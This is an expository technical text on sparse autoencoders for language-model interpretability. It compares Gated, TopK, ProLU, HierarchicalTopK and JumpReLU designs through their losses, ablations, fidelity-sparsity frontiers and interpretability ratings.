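Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1 baselines on three language models. On GELU-1L, a one-layer model, they used the MLP neuron activations, which made the test similar to Anthropic's 2023 study. On the other two models, they used the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. Most of the Gated SAEs had 131,072 latents and most baselines had 196,608, so that a training step required about the same compute for both. Training used 1.2 billion activations for GELU-1L and Gemma-7B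 and 1.6 billion for Pythia-2.8B.

The main result was that Gated SAEs needed about half the L0 for the same loss recovered at many sites. The MLP output at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B is typical. In each row of this table, the two autoencoders have nearly equal fidelity:

| Baseline: loss recovered | Baseline: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Gated: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.7% | 22.0 | 70.8% | 12.4 |
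| 72.8% | 29.0 | 72.6% | 16.1 |
| 78.4% | 79.8 | 78.4% | 38.3 |

The Gated SAEs use 44% to 52% fewer active latents. The gain looks smaller when measured at equal L0. With about 22 active latents, delta LM loss is 0.0117 for the baseline and 0.0100 for the Gated SAE, a reduction of 15%. Both losses are small because the model depends little on this MLP, and setting its output to zero raises the loss by only 0.04. Errors matter more in the residual stream at layer 4, where the Gated SAE with about 16 active latents lowers delta LM loss from the baseline's 0.21 to 0.13.

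Some of the largest gaps between Gated SAEs and baselines, especially in Gemma-7B, come from baselines that trained badly. In the residual stream at layer 27, only 1% to 3% of the baselines' latents activated during the last million tokens. These baselines recovered 39% to 62% of the loss, while Gated SAEs, with about 30% of their latents alive, recovered 82% to 90%. The baselines had too many dead latents for this to be a good test of the gate. The comparison at layer 13 is more informative. A baseline there with 99% of its latents alive recovered 97.7% of the loss using 17.5 active latents per token, while a Gated SAE recovered 98.3% using 5.4.

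It is unclear how much better the baselines might have done with more tuning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues searched for the best baseline learning rate on GELU-1L. For the larger models, they rescaled the baseline's reconstruction error and used higher learning rates. They saw no noticeable difference in the frontier and did not search further.

The frontiers also have no error bars, because training enough repeats would have taken too much compute. The paper's Gemma tables contain a few repeated runs with the same listed settings, and these differ by less than 1.5 percentage points in loss recovered. This is only a rough guide to the noise, but the gap at an L0 of 22 in the Pythia example is over 4 points.

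The paper's main text reports that Gated SAEs were better at every site, but an appendix notes one exception, in Gemma-7B. Judging by the tables, this appears to be the MLP output at layer 27, where a baseline SAE with 20.5 active latents recovered 95.0% of the loss and a Gated SAE with 20.3 recovered 94.1%. Very few latents were alive in either SAE.

At the layer 27 attention output, one baseline had an L0 of 0.0, so its reconstruction was essentially the same constant for every token, yet it "recovered" 121% of the loss. Gemma-7B predicted the test text better with this constant than with its own activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the test text differed from the model's training data. They also found that replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss, so loss recovered can't rank autoencoders at such a site.

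Anthropic independently confirmed the general result. It compared Gated and L1 autoencoders by L0 and squared error and found a significant benefit from the gate. TopK autoencoders gave a similar benefit.

### How much of the gain comes from removing shrinkage

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage by the relative reconstruction bias, which avoids the overestimate in Wright and Sharkey's comparison of lengths:

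$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error that rescaling can achieve, so a value below 1 means that the reconstructions are too short. If a reconstruction lacks a tenth of the activation's squared length but is otherwise perfect, both averages are 0.9 of that squared length and $\gamma$ is 1, correctly indicating no shrinkage.

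For the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the baselines' $\gamma$ fell from 0.895 at an L0 of 330 to 0.715 at an L0 of 11. The sparsest baseline's reconstructions would need to be 40% longer to correct for this shrinkage. For Gated SAEs at the same site, $\gamma$ stayed between 0.99 and 1.04, so the gate does remove shrinkage, as intended.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time on GELU-1L:

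| Change to the Gated SAE | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|
| The auxiliary term also trains the decoder | Worse |
| No rescaling number, so the paths differ only in their biases | Slightly worse |
| Separate encoder directions for the two paths | Slightly worse |

The unfrozen decoder result supports the argument for protecting the dictionary from the penalty. Separate directions give the encoder more freedom and many more parameters but don't improve the results, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from extra capacity. The two slight differences may just be noise between runs.

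In another experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether better magnitudes alone could explain the gain. They took trained L1 baselines of the same width as the Gated SAEs, froze the encoder and decoder, and trained only a scale and a shift for each latent's magnitude. They called this "rescale & shift".

The shift can correct shrinkage that Wright and Sharkey's repair could not, because their repair only scaled the activations. If shrinkage has reduced activations of 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 3.5, adding 0.5 restores both, which no single scaling factor can do.

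This repair removed shrinkage but improved the frontier only a little, leaving most of the gap to Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated SAEs also learn better encoder and decoder directions.

### Testing the dictionary without its encoder

An autoencoder can reconstruct badly because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder selects the wrong ones for a given input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by discarding the encoders of trained SAEs and using a stronger algorithm to select directions from the same dictionaries. They call this inference-time optimization.

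Finding the best combination of, say, 20 directions from a dictionary of over 100,000 is intractable, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a greedy method called gradient pursuit. Starting with no directions, it adds the one that best matches the part of the activation still missing from the reconstruction, then adjusts the weights of all the directions chosen so far. It repeats this until it reaches the target number of directions. The weights can't be negative because an SAE's activations can't be. Gradient pursuit may not find the best combination, but the researchers treat its result as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve with that dictionary.

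Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most target levels of sparsity, but the best baseline dictionary was almost as good as the best gated one. The best baseline had an L0 of about 100 with its own encoder, while the best Gated SAE had an L0 of about 20 to 30. For choosing just 10 directions per input, a dictionary trained at an L0 of around 100 worked better than one trained at 10.

Rescaling and shifting the baseline's activations explained little of the gain, and the best dictionaries are nearly equal. The remaining candidate for most of the gain is the encoder's choice of active latents. Another result from the same appendix supports this explanation. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit helped Gated SAEs much less than it helped baselines, so the gated encoder was already closer to the upper bound.

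The dictionary still matters at low L0, because a strong L1 penalty seems to damage the baseline's dictionary. The near-tie shows that L1 training can find a good dictionary, but that baseline was trained with a weak penalty and so avoided most of the damage. An ordinary L1 autoencoder needs a stronger penalty to reach an L0 of 20, since with the weak one it activates about 100 latents. So at an L0 of 20, the Gated SAE probably benefits from both a better choice of latents and a better dictionary.

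One could also train a baseline with a weak penalty and then replace its encoder with gradient pursuit. This would be slower, because the algorithm has to search again for every activation. It would also make it harder to trace a latent's activation back through the encoder weights. There is also an old worry that a strong algorithm may find features that the language model itself can't access, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard as an open question.

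### Weak activations and the count of active latents

A latent with an activation of 0.01 adds as much to L0 as one with an activation of 10. Baselines tend to have many barely active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that pruning these weak activations after training might close some of the gap, since it would be an easy way to imitate the gate's threshold. They suspect that weak activations may also help explain the dictionary result, because a baseline with a measured L0 of 100 may get most of its reconstruction from far fewer latents.

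The rescale-and-shift experiment does not test this possibility, because it is designed to correct the magnitudes of the baseline's active latents, not to remove the weak ones. To close the whole gap in the Pythia example, pruning would have to cut the baseline's L0 from 22 to about 12 with almost no loss of fidelity. That seems unlikely, but without a pruning experiment we can't say how much of the reduction a simple cutoff would achieve. If a cutoff achieved most of it, the Gated SAE would still have the better frontier as published, but the two autoencoders would differ less in what they had learned.

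### Whether the latents stayed interpretable

The tanh penalty had improved the frontier but apparently made latents harder to interpret, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether the gate did too. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. Half of each set came from Gated SAEs and half from baselines, and the raters did not know which. The raters were co-authors of the paper or colleagues with experience of such work. For each latent, they looked at text that activated it, tried to write an explanation, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

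With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than baseline latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test for greater interpretability gave p = 0.060, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for significance. Separate tests gave p = 0.15 for Pythia-2.8B and p = 0.13 for Gemma-7B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to baseline latents, but could not definitively say that they were more interpretable. The main concern after the tanh experiment was a loss of interpretability, and the interval makes a large overall loss unlikely.

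The difference was largest for MLP outputs (0.40, p = 0.003), while attention outputs and the residual stream showed almost none. The researchers also split the data by layer and by rater. With that many comparisons, a strong result at one site is worth a follow-up but isn't firm evidence.

The ratings depended especially on the text that activated each latent most strongly, so they provide little evidence about weak activations, where a gate and a plain ReLU differ most. The study also did not test whether the latents correspond to anything the language model uses in its computation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be only weakly related to how easy the latents are to interpret.

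## TopK autoencoders fix the number of active latents

A Gated SAE still uses an L1 penalty to determine which latents are active. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and built sparsity into the activation function. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error. The design comes from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013 as an alternative to the L1 penalty.

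### Selection by rank

The decoder is the usual one. The encoder and the loss are

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and five latents have pre-activations of 4.1, 2.4, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.2. TopK keeps 4.1 and 2.4 and zeroes the others. On another token, where the two largest pre-activations are 1.7 and 0.9, TopK keeps the 1.7. Gao and colleagues note that this makes TopK equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token so that exactly $k$ latents pass it.

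The loss needs no sparsity penalty because L0 is $k$ whatever the weights are. Without a penalty, making activations too small doesn't lower the loss. In the earlier example of one latent whose column equals the input, the loss is $(1 - f)^2$, which is lowest at the correct activation of 1.

The choice of latents has no useful gradient of its own, but it still changes during training. For a latent among the top $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

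$$-2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Gradient descent raises the latent's activation if the remaining error points along its direction $d_i$ and lowers it if the error points the other way, in which case the latent may eventually drop out of the top $k$. A latent outside the top $k$ gets no gradient from that token, so one that never reaches the top $k$ stops learning. Gao and colleagues counter this with an auxiliary loss for dead latents and an encoder initialized parallel to the decoder.

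TopK also removes the need to search for a suitable $\lambda$. A researcher who wants an L0 of 50 sets $k$ to 50. The $k$ largest values could include negative ones, so the code adds a ReLU, but at reasonable values of $k$ the ReLU made no visible difference to training. The decoder columns don't need a fixed length either, because there is no sparsity penalty that longer columns and smaller activations could reduce. Gao and colleagues fixed the length anyway because it slightly lowered the error.

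TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal, and later methods let the number vary.

### A rival with learned thresholds

One of the methods that Gao and colleagues compared with TopK was ProLU, which Taggart (2024) had proposed in *ProLU*, a forum post from that April. ProLU treats the encoder bias as a threshold. If $m$ is a latent's pre-activation before the bias and $b$ is the bias, then

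$$\text{ProLU}(m, b) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m + b > 0 \text{ and } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the bias $b$ is negative, this is the same function as JumpReLU with a threshold of $-b$. It also closely resembles TRec, an activation function from a 2014 paper on autoencoders without biases.

Taggart wanted an activation function that treats weak and strong activations alike, which a ReLU with a negative bias does not.

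The bias is hard to train because a tiny change in $b$ almost never changes the output, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent would leave it where it started. Taggart tried two substitutes for this derivative. ProLU-ReLU uses the derivative that $b$ would have in an ordinary ReLU, which is 1 whenever the latent is active. ProLU-STE uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the derivative of a step function with that of a smoother function during backpropagation. This gives a derivative of $m$ for the bias and $1 + m$ for the pre-activation, so strongly active latents get larger updates.

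Both versions keep an L1 penalty. Taggart reported that ProLU improved on the frontier of ordinary ReLU autoencoders, including ones trained with a penalty on the square roots of activations, but he was unsure why. When he plotted squared error against the L1 norm, which is the quantity that training penalizes, plain ReLU autoencoders were on the best curve throughout. He suggested that the substitute gradients may happen to point more towards a low L0, in which case the improvement would have little to do with the treatment of magnitudes.

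### TopK against ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders

At a width of 32,768, TopK had lower normalised MSE than ReLU and ProLU at a given L0, and Gated autoencoders did about as well as TopK. Gao and colleagues do not name the language model used for this comparison, but it is probably GPT-4, because the errors of about 0.4 to 0.6 match their GPT-4 results and are well above their values for GPT-2 small. With L0 fixed at 128, TopK's error also fell faster than ReLU's as the dictionary got wider.

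In a comparison using 131,072 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, TopK had a lower delta LM loss at a given L0 than every alternative, including Gated. At an L0 of 128, TopK reconstructions also raised the language model's loss less than another method's reconstructions with the same squared error. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-4, though they trusted those runs less.

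In their June 2024 preprint, Gao and colleagues describe TopK as "comparable to Gated" in a caption but rank it best overall in the text. The two statements are consistent because the caption covers only squared error, while the ranking also takes downstream loss into account. Both statements remain in the version published at ICLR 2025. The paper therefore supports the claim that TopK beats Gated autoencoders on delta LM loss, but it shows roughly a tie on squared error.

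The baselines were reasonably strong. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried 20 combinations of penalty and learning rate for ReLU, 15 for Gated and 18 for ProLU, with both of its substitute gradients. Training lasted six or eight epochs of 6.4 billion tokens. The baselines generally had no more dead latents than the TopK autoencoders, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the Gated comparison on Gemma-7B. ProLU-STE was harder to compare because its L0 fell below 25 even with a small penalty, so its GPT-2 results cover only the sparse end of the frontier.

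In Anthropic's comparison that June, TopK and Gated autoencoders gave similar gains over the L1 baseline. This agrees with the tie on squared error, but the comparison didn't test the downstream advantage. The gains probably didn't come from favourable tuning, because Anthropic had tuned the two newer methods less than its standard recipe and had not added the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

### Frequent latents and weak activations

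Anthropic also counted how many latents were active on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Some of the difference between the two TopK rows is unavoidable. The frequencies of an autoencoder's latents add up to its L0, so raising $k$ makes latents more frequent on average. But this can't explain why TopK with $k = 20$ has four times as many latents active on more than 1% of tokens as the standard autoencoder, whose L0 is nearly twice as high. The Gated autoencoder has many latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, but fewer active on more than 1% than the standard autoencoder has.

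These counts matter because a latent that is active on a large share of tokens contributes a lot to the reconstruction and can be hard to explain. In Anthropic's blind interpretability ratings, the new methods did no worse than the L1 baseline. An automated test on 200 to 250 latents per run gave a similar result. It measured how well an explanation written by a language model predicts a latent's activations. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 20$ and a Gated autoencoder scored as well as a standard autoencoder that was sparser but had much worse reconstruction.

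The human raters saw only the top-activating text and the upper intervals of each latent's activations. Anthropic hid the lowest intervals because their patterns would have revealed which method produced the latent. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about weak activations, where TopK differs most from a ReLU.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU autoencoders of the same width and similar L0 using Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that explains a latent with a set of short token patterns, such as a particular word before a comma. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that fit the patterns, and precision is the share of matching text on which the latent is active. TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU autoencoders and over 0.9 times the precision. The higher recall suggests that fewer of the TopK activations were spurious, but the patterns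 can capture only simple token sequences. Gao and colleagues also found that many randomly chosen activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, had no single clear meaning.

### Recomputing the values of active latents

The better frontier could come from more accurate activations, a better choice of latents, or a better dictionary. Anthropic pointed out that a method could eliminate shrinkage and greatly reduce squared error while leaving the dictionary directions unchanged. In the rescale-and-shift test for Gated SAEs, magnitudes had explained little of the improvement, but the test applied the same correction to a given latent on every token.

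Gao and colleagues used a more flexible test, which they call refinement. They ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active on each token, and froze that set and the decoder. They then searched for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest squared error possible on that token with those latents and decoder directions.

For an input $x = 4d_1 + d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, an L1 autoencoder with $\lambda = 1$ activates the right latents at 3.5 and 0.5, giving a squared error of 0.5. Refinement restores the activations to 4 and 1, removing the error. If the encoder instead activates an unrelated third latent in place of the one for $d_2$, refinement can still raise the first activation to 4 and set the third to zero, but it can't add $d_2$, so a squared error of 1 remains.

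In ReLU autoencoders, refinement tended to raise activations, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and had no bias in either direction. Refinement noticeably reduced squared error and the language model's loss for both designs, but it closed only part of the gap between the designs, and Gao and colleagues do not give a percentage.

The remainder of the gap must then come from the choice of latents, the dictionary or both. This agrees with the Gated SAE experiments.

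Refinement helps TopK even though TopK has no shrinkage to correct. When the directions of two active latents overlap, the best value for each depends on whether the other is active. The encoder computes every pre-activation with one fixed matrix, so it can't take this into account separately for each token, as refinement can.

### The same test on synthetic data

A replication from July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the L1 and TopK comparison with known features. One independent researcher ran it on the toy network from the opening section. The network had dropped the 10 least important of its 32 features, so there were 22 left to find. The study counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. The averages over three seeds were:

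| Method | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.00031 | 11% |

TopK again had the better frontier, but the size of its lead depended heavily on L0. The tenfold lead near an L0 of 13 shrank to about sevenfold at 9. Interpolating the TopK curve to 4.42, the L0 of the sparsest L1 autoencoder, gives a lead of only about twofold.

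The last column shows why these autoencoders shouldn't be judged by reconstruction alone. Going from $k = 4$ to $k = 13$ cuts the loss by a factor of 34, but the share of recovered features drops from 100% to 11%. An input contains only 1.6 active features on average (5% of 32), and 13 latents can reconstruct the 8-dimensional input without matching any of them.

The exact shares are sensitive to retraining, though. When the study retrained the autoencoders with a deterministic version of its code, the one with $k = 4$ still recovered all 22 features, and the one with $k = 13$ recovered 18. The autoencoder with the lower $k$ still recovered more features, but the sharp drop in recovery at high $k$ disappeared.

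The replication also included the refinement test, on an L1 and a TopK autoencoder that each had about 4 active latents:

| Method | Reduction in its own squared error | Average change in activations |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The changes in activations support the account of shrinkage. L1 activations were far too low on average, while TopK activations had no overall bias. The 91.2% is the reduction in the L1 autoencoder's own error after refinement. The study calls it the share of the "reconstruction gap" that refinement recovers, which is easy to misread as the share of the L1 autoencoder's distance from TopK.

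Refinement may even have reversed the ranking. Applying both reductions to the average losses above gives about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. These estimates are rough because the refinement test used a separate batch of data and the L1 autoencoder had slightly more active latents. They suggest that activation magnitudes could account for the whole L1 deficit in this toy setting, whereas in the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, a deficit remained after refinement. The toy result confirms that shrinkage exists and that TopK avoids it, but it doesn't show how much shrinkage matters in a language model.

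### Changing k after training

Since $k$ is a number in the activation function, a researcher can change it after training. Gao and colleagues measured the error of trained TopK autoencoders at other values of $k$, written $k'$.

When $k'$ was below the training value, the strongest latents alone gave a reasonable partial reconstruction, and adding the next strongest steadily improved it. Squared error kept improving when $k'$ was slightly above the training value but became substantially worse at higher values, although the effect on the language model's loss was milder. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a kind of overfitting to $k$. The training loss never includes latents ranked below $k$, so nothing ensures that their directions and pre-activations would improve the reconstruction.

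An L1 autoencoder does not have this problem, because every latent with a positive pre-activation takes part in training. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and keeping only its largest activations at test time was sometimes better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. So pruning can sometimes improve L1 baselines like those used for Gated SAEs, but the result doesn't show how much of the gap to a Gated or TopK autoencoder it would close.

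To reduce the overfitting, Gao and colleagues trained on two values of $k$ at once, a method they call Multi-TopK. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with the top $k$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}$$

For $k = 32$, Multi-TopK trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the activation with 32 latents and, at one-eighth of the weight, with 128. Squared error then kept improving at every $k'$, and one fixed threshold could replace the top-$k$ rule at test time with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. However, Multi-TopK was slightly worse than ordinary TopK at $k$ itself. The ICLR version of the paper omits these experiments.

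### One dictionary for every budget up to K

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, trains on every number of active latents from 1 to a maximum $K$. Let $\hat{x}_j$ be the reconstruction that uses only the $j$ largest activations. The loss is the average of the squared errors:

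$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hierarchical}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert x - \hat{x}_j\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose $K = 3$ and the input is the sum of three perpendicular directions with activations of 4, 2 and 1. The strongest latent alone leaves a squared error of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. With two latents the error is 1, and with three it is 0, so the loss, which averages the three errors, is 2. Ordinary TopK with $k = 3$ would have a loss of 0, so training on this input would not change the latents. HierarchicalTopK can still lower its loss by finding a direction that captures more of the input with the first latent.

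The strongest activation appears in all $K$ reconstructions and the weakest in only one, so this loss puts most weight on the leading latents. Each activation has the same value in every reconstruction that includes it. If the latents' directions overlap, the best value for a latent used alone may differ from its best value alongside 127 others, so the trained value has to be a compromise.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 1 billion training tokens. They trained one HierarchicalTopK dictionary with $K = 128$ and compared it with separate TopK dictionaries for $k$ = 32, 64 and 128, separate BatchTopK dictionaries with the same average numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU dictionaries at various penalties. In their plot of FVU against L0, the single dictionary matched or beat the separately trained ones at every sparsity level.

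At an L0 of 64, where they give exact values for explained variance, the result is a tie:

| Dictionary | Top 64 latents per token | One fixed threshold, average L0 of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| HierarchicalTopK, trained up to 128 | 0.8570 | 0.8567 |
| BatchTopK, trained at 64 | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| TopK, trained at 64 | 0.8577 | 0.8511 |

The ordinary TopK dictionary does better by 0.0007 when it selects latents the same way it did in training. The main gain at this point on the frontier is convenience, because one dictionary can replace several and a researcher can choose L0 after training.

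The difference was much larger with very few latents. Using only the strongest latent on each token, the HierarchicalTopK dictionary explained 46% of the variance, compared with 35% for an ordinary TopK dictionary. With two latents, the figures were 54% and 44%. The TopK dictionary had been trained with $k = 128$, so the test shows the advantage over a dictionary used far from its training value of $k$. One trained with $k = 1$ or $k = 2$ might have done better.

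The leading latents matter because researchers often interpret a dictionary by reading text where its latents are strongly active. For ordinary TopK and BatchTopK, dictionaries trained with 128 active latents tended to score lower on automated interpretability than those trained with 32. The HierarchicalTopK dictionary scored almost the same at both settings. It also kept more latents in use when the researchers lowered L0 at test time. In the other two designs, lowering L0 from 128 to 32 increased the number of latents that were active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. Balagansky and colleagues did not check the interpretability scores against human ratings.

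Each of the 128 reconstructions used in training adds one latent to the previous one, so a running sum can produce them all without computing each from scratch. A straightforward implementation stores every intermediate result, and at $K = 128$ it took 44 milliseconds per training step and 19.8 GiB of memory. Custom GPU code reduced these to 10.6 milliseconds and 2.9 GiB, close to the figures for ordinary TopK. Computing the loss only for $j = 1$ and every eighth value after that gave indistinguishable results.

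The main exception was a second language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. At layer 14, HierarchicalTopK matched or beat the separate dictionaries up to an L0 of 64 but fell behind them at 128. It may have fallen behind because it compromises between small and large budgets. Results from Gemma fit this explanation, since a loss that used only 1, 64 and 128 latents gave worse reconstructions below 128 but better ones above it. Changing the budgets in the loss therefore improves fidelity at some L0s and reduces it at others. A researcher who needs only one L0 has little reason to prefer HierarchicalTopK for its reconstructions.

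## JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number of active latents vary

A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to reconstruct. Two methods from 2024 removed this restriction. In July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which compares each pre-activation with a learned threshold instead of with the other pre-activations on the same token. BatchTopK, which followed in December, still ranks pre-activations, but across thousands of tokens at once.

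### A threshold and a penalty on the count

The JumpReLU function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta$. Suppose every threshold in the earlier TopK example with $k = 2$ is 1. On the token with pre-activations of 4.1, 2.4, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.2, three latents are active. On the token where the two largest are 1.7 and 0.9, only one is. The average is still 2.

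A Gated autoencoder with shared encoder directions computes the same function, so the new part is the training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped both the L1 penalty and the auxiliary term and minimized

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$. The sum is simply the number of active latents. An active latent costs $\lambda$ whether its activation is 0.1 or 10, so the penalty causes no shrinkage. Smaller activations with longer decoder columns would not lower it either. The researchers fixed the column lengths anyway, and later found that removing the constraint left the frontier unchanged.

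However, this loss gives the thresholds no gradient, for the same reason that ProLU's bias has none. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and the pre-activation is 0.7, raising $\theta$ to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The loss changes only by a jump when the threshold crosses the pre-activation.

The count gives no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights either, but this matters less because they can train on reconstruction error alone, as in a TopK autoencoder, while the thresholds control sparsity.

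### The gradient of the average loss

For one token, the loss is a step function of the threshold. The steps occur at different thresholds for different tokens, so the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly. This average is the training objective, and its derivative with respect to the threshold is generally not zero.

We can find the derivative by raising the threshold of latent $i$ from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is tiny. This affects only the tokens whose pre-activation lies between the two values. They make up a share $p_i(\theta)\,\delta$ of all tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation. The latent switches off on each of these tokens, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda$.

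Switching the latent off also changes the squared error. Let $e$ be what remains of the input after subtracting the decoder bias and the contributions of all the other active latents. With latent $i$ active at $\theta$, the squared error is $\lVert e - \theta d_i\rVert^2$. Without it, the error is $\lVert e\rVert^2$. The increase is

$$I_i(x) = \lVert e\rVert^2 - \lVert e - \theta d_i\rVert^2 = 2\theta\,d_i\cdot e - \theta^2\lVert d_i\rVert^2$$

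Adding the two effects and dividing by $\delta$ gives the derivative of the average loss:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write $I_i(x)$ more compactly as $2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x})$. The two forms agree if a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active.

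The bracket compares the benefit of using the latent at its threshold with the penalty $\lambda$ for an active latent. If the average benefit is larger, the derivative is positive, so gradient descent lowers the threshold and the latent becomes active more often. If the average benefit is smaller, the threshold rises.

In the simplest case, the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the pre-activation equals the correct activation. Then $d_i \cdot e = \theta$, so $I_i = \theta^2$, and the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 4 stays at 4 and one of 0.6 becomes zero. The L1 penalty with the same coefficient turned these into 3.5 and 0.1. The L0 penalty therefore removes more of the weak activations than L1 does, but it does not shrink the strong ones.

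The derivative also accounts for false positives, such as the English token that gave the French latent a pre-activation of 0.3. If the remainder $e$ has no component along the French direction, then $d_i \cdot e = 0$ and $I_i = -0.09$. Using the latent makes the reconstruction worse, so training would raise a threshold near 0.3 even without a sparsity penalty.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

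A training batch almost never contains a token whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the tokens in a narrow window around it. For a batch of $N$ tokens, their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$K$ is a weighting function called a kernel, and $\varepsilon$ is its bandwidth. The JumpReLU paper uses a rectangular kernel, which is 1 inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold and 0 outside it. Statisticians use the same technique, kernel density estimation, to estimate a probability density from a sample.

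For example, in a batch of 4,096 tokens with a bandwidth of 0.001, a latent with 8 tokens in its window has a density estimate of 8 / (4,096 × 0.001), or about 1.95. If $I_i$ averages 0.0020 over those 8 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.0006, the estimated gradient is 1.95 × (0.0020 − 0.0006), or about 0.0027. The gradient is positive, so the threshold falls slightly.

Ordinary training software can compute this estimate if the researcher replaces two derivatives in the backward pass:

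$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \;\to\; -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,H(z-\theta) \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The chain rule then gives the estimate above. This is a straight-through estimator, like the one in ProLU-STE, but it has a clearer justification because the substitute derivatives estimate the true gradient of the average loss. The substitute derivatives apply only to the thresholds, and the encoder weights receive their usual gradient through the active latents.

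If the bandwidth is too small, few tokens fall in the window and the estimate is mostly noise. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that the thresholds then fail to train at all and the autoencoders do not become sparse. If the bandwidth is too large, the estimate is steady but biased, because it includes tokens far from the threshold. The resulting autoencoders are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could.

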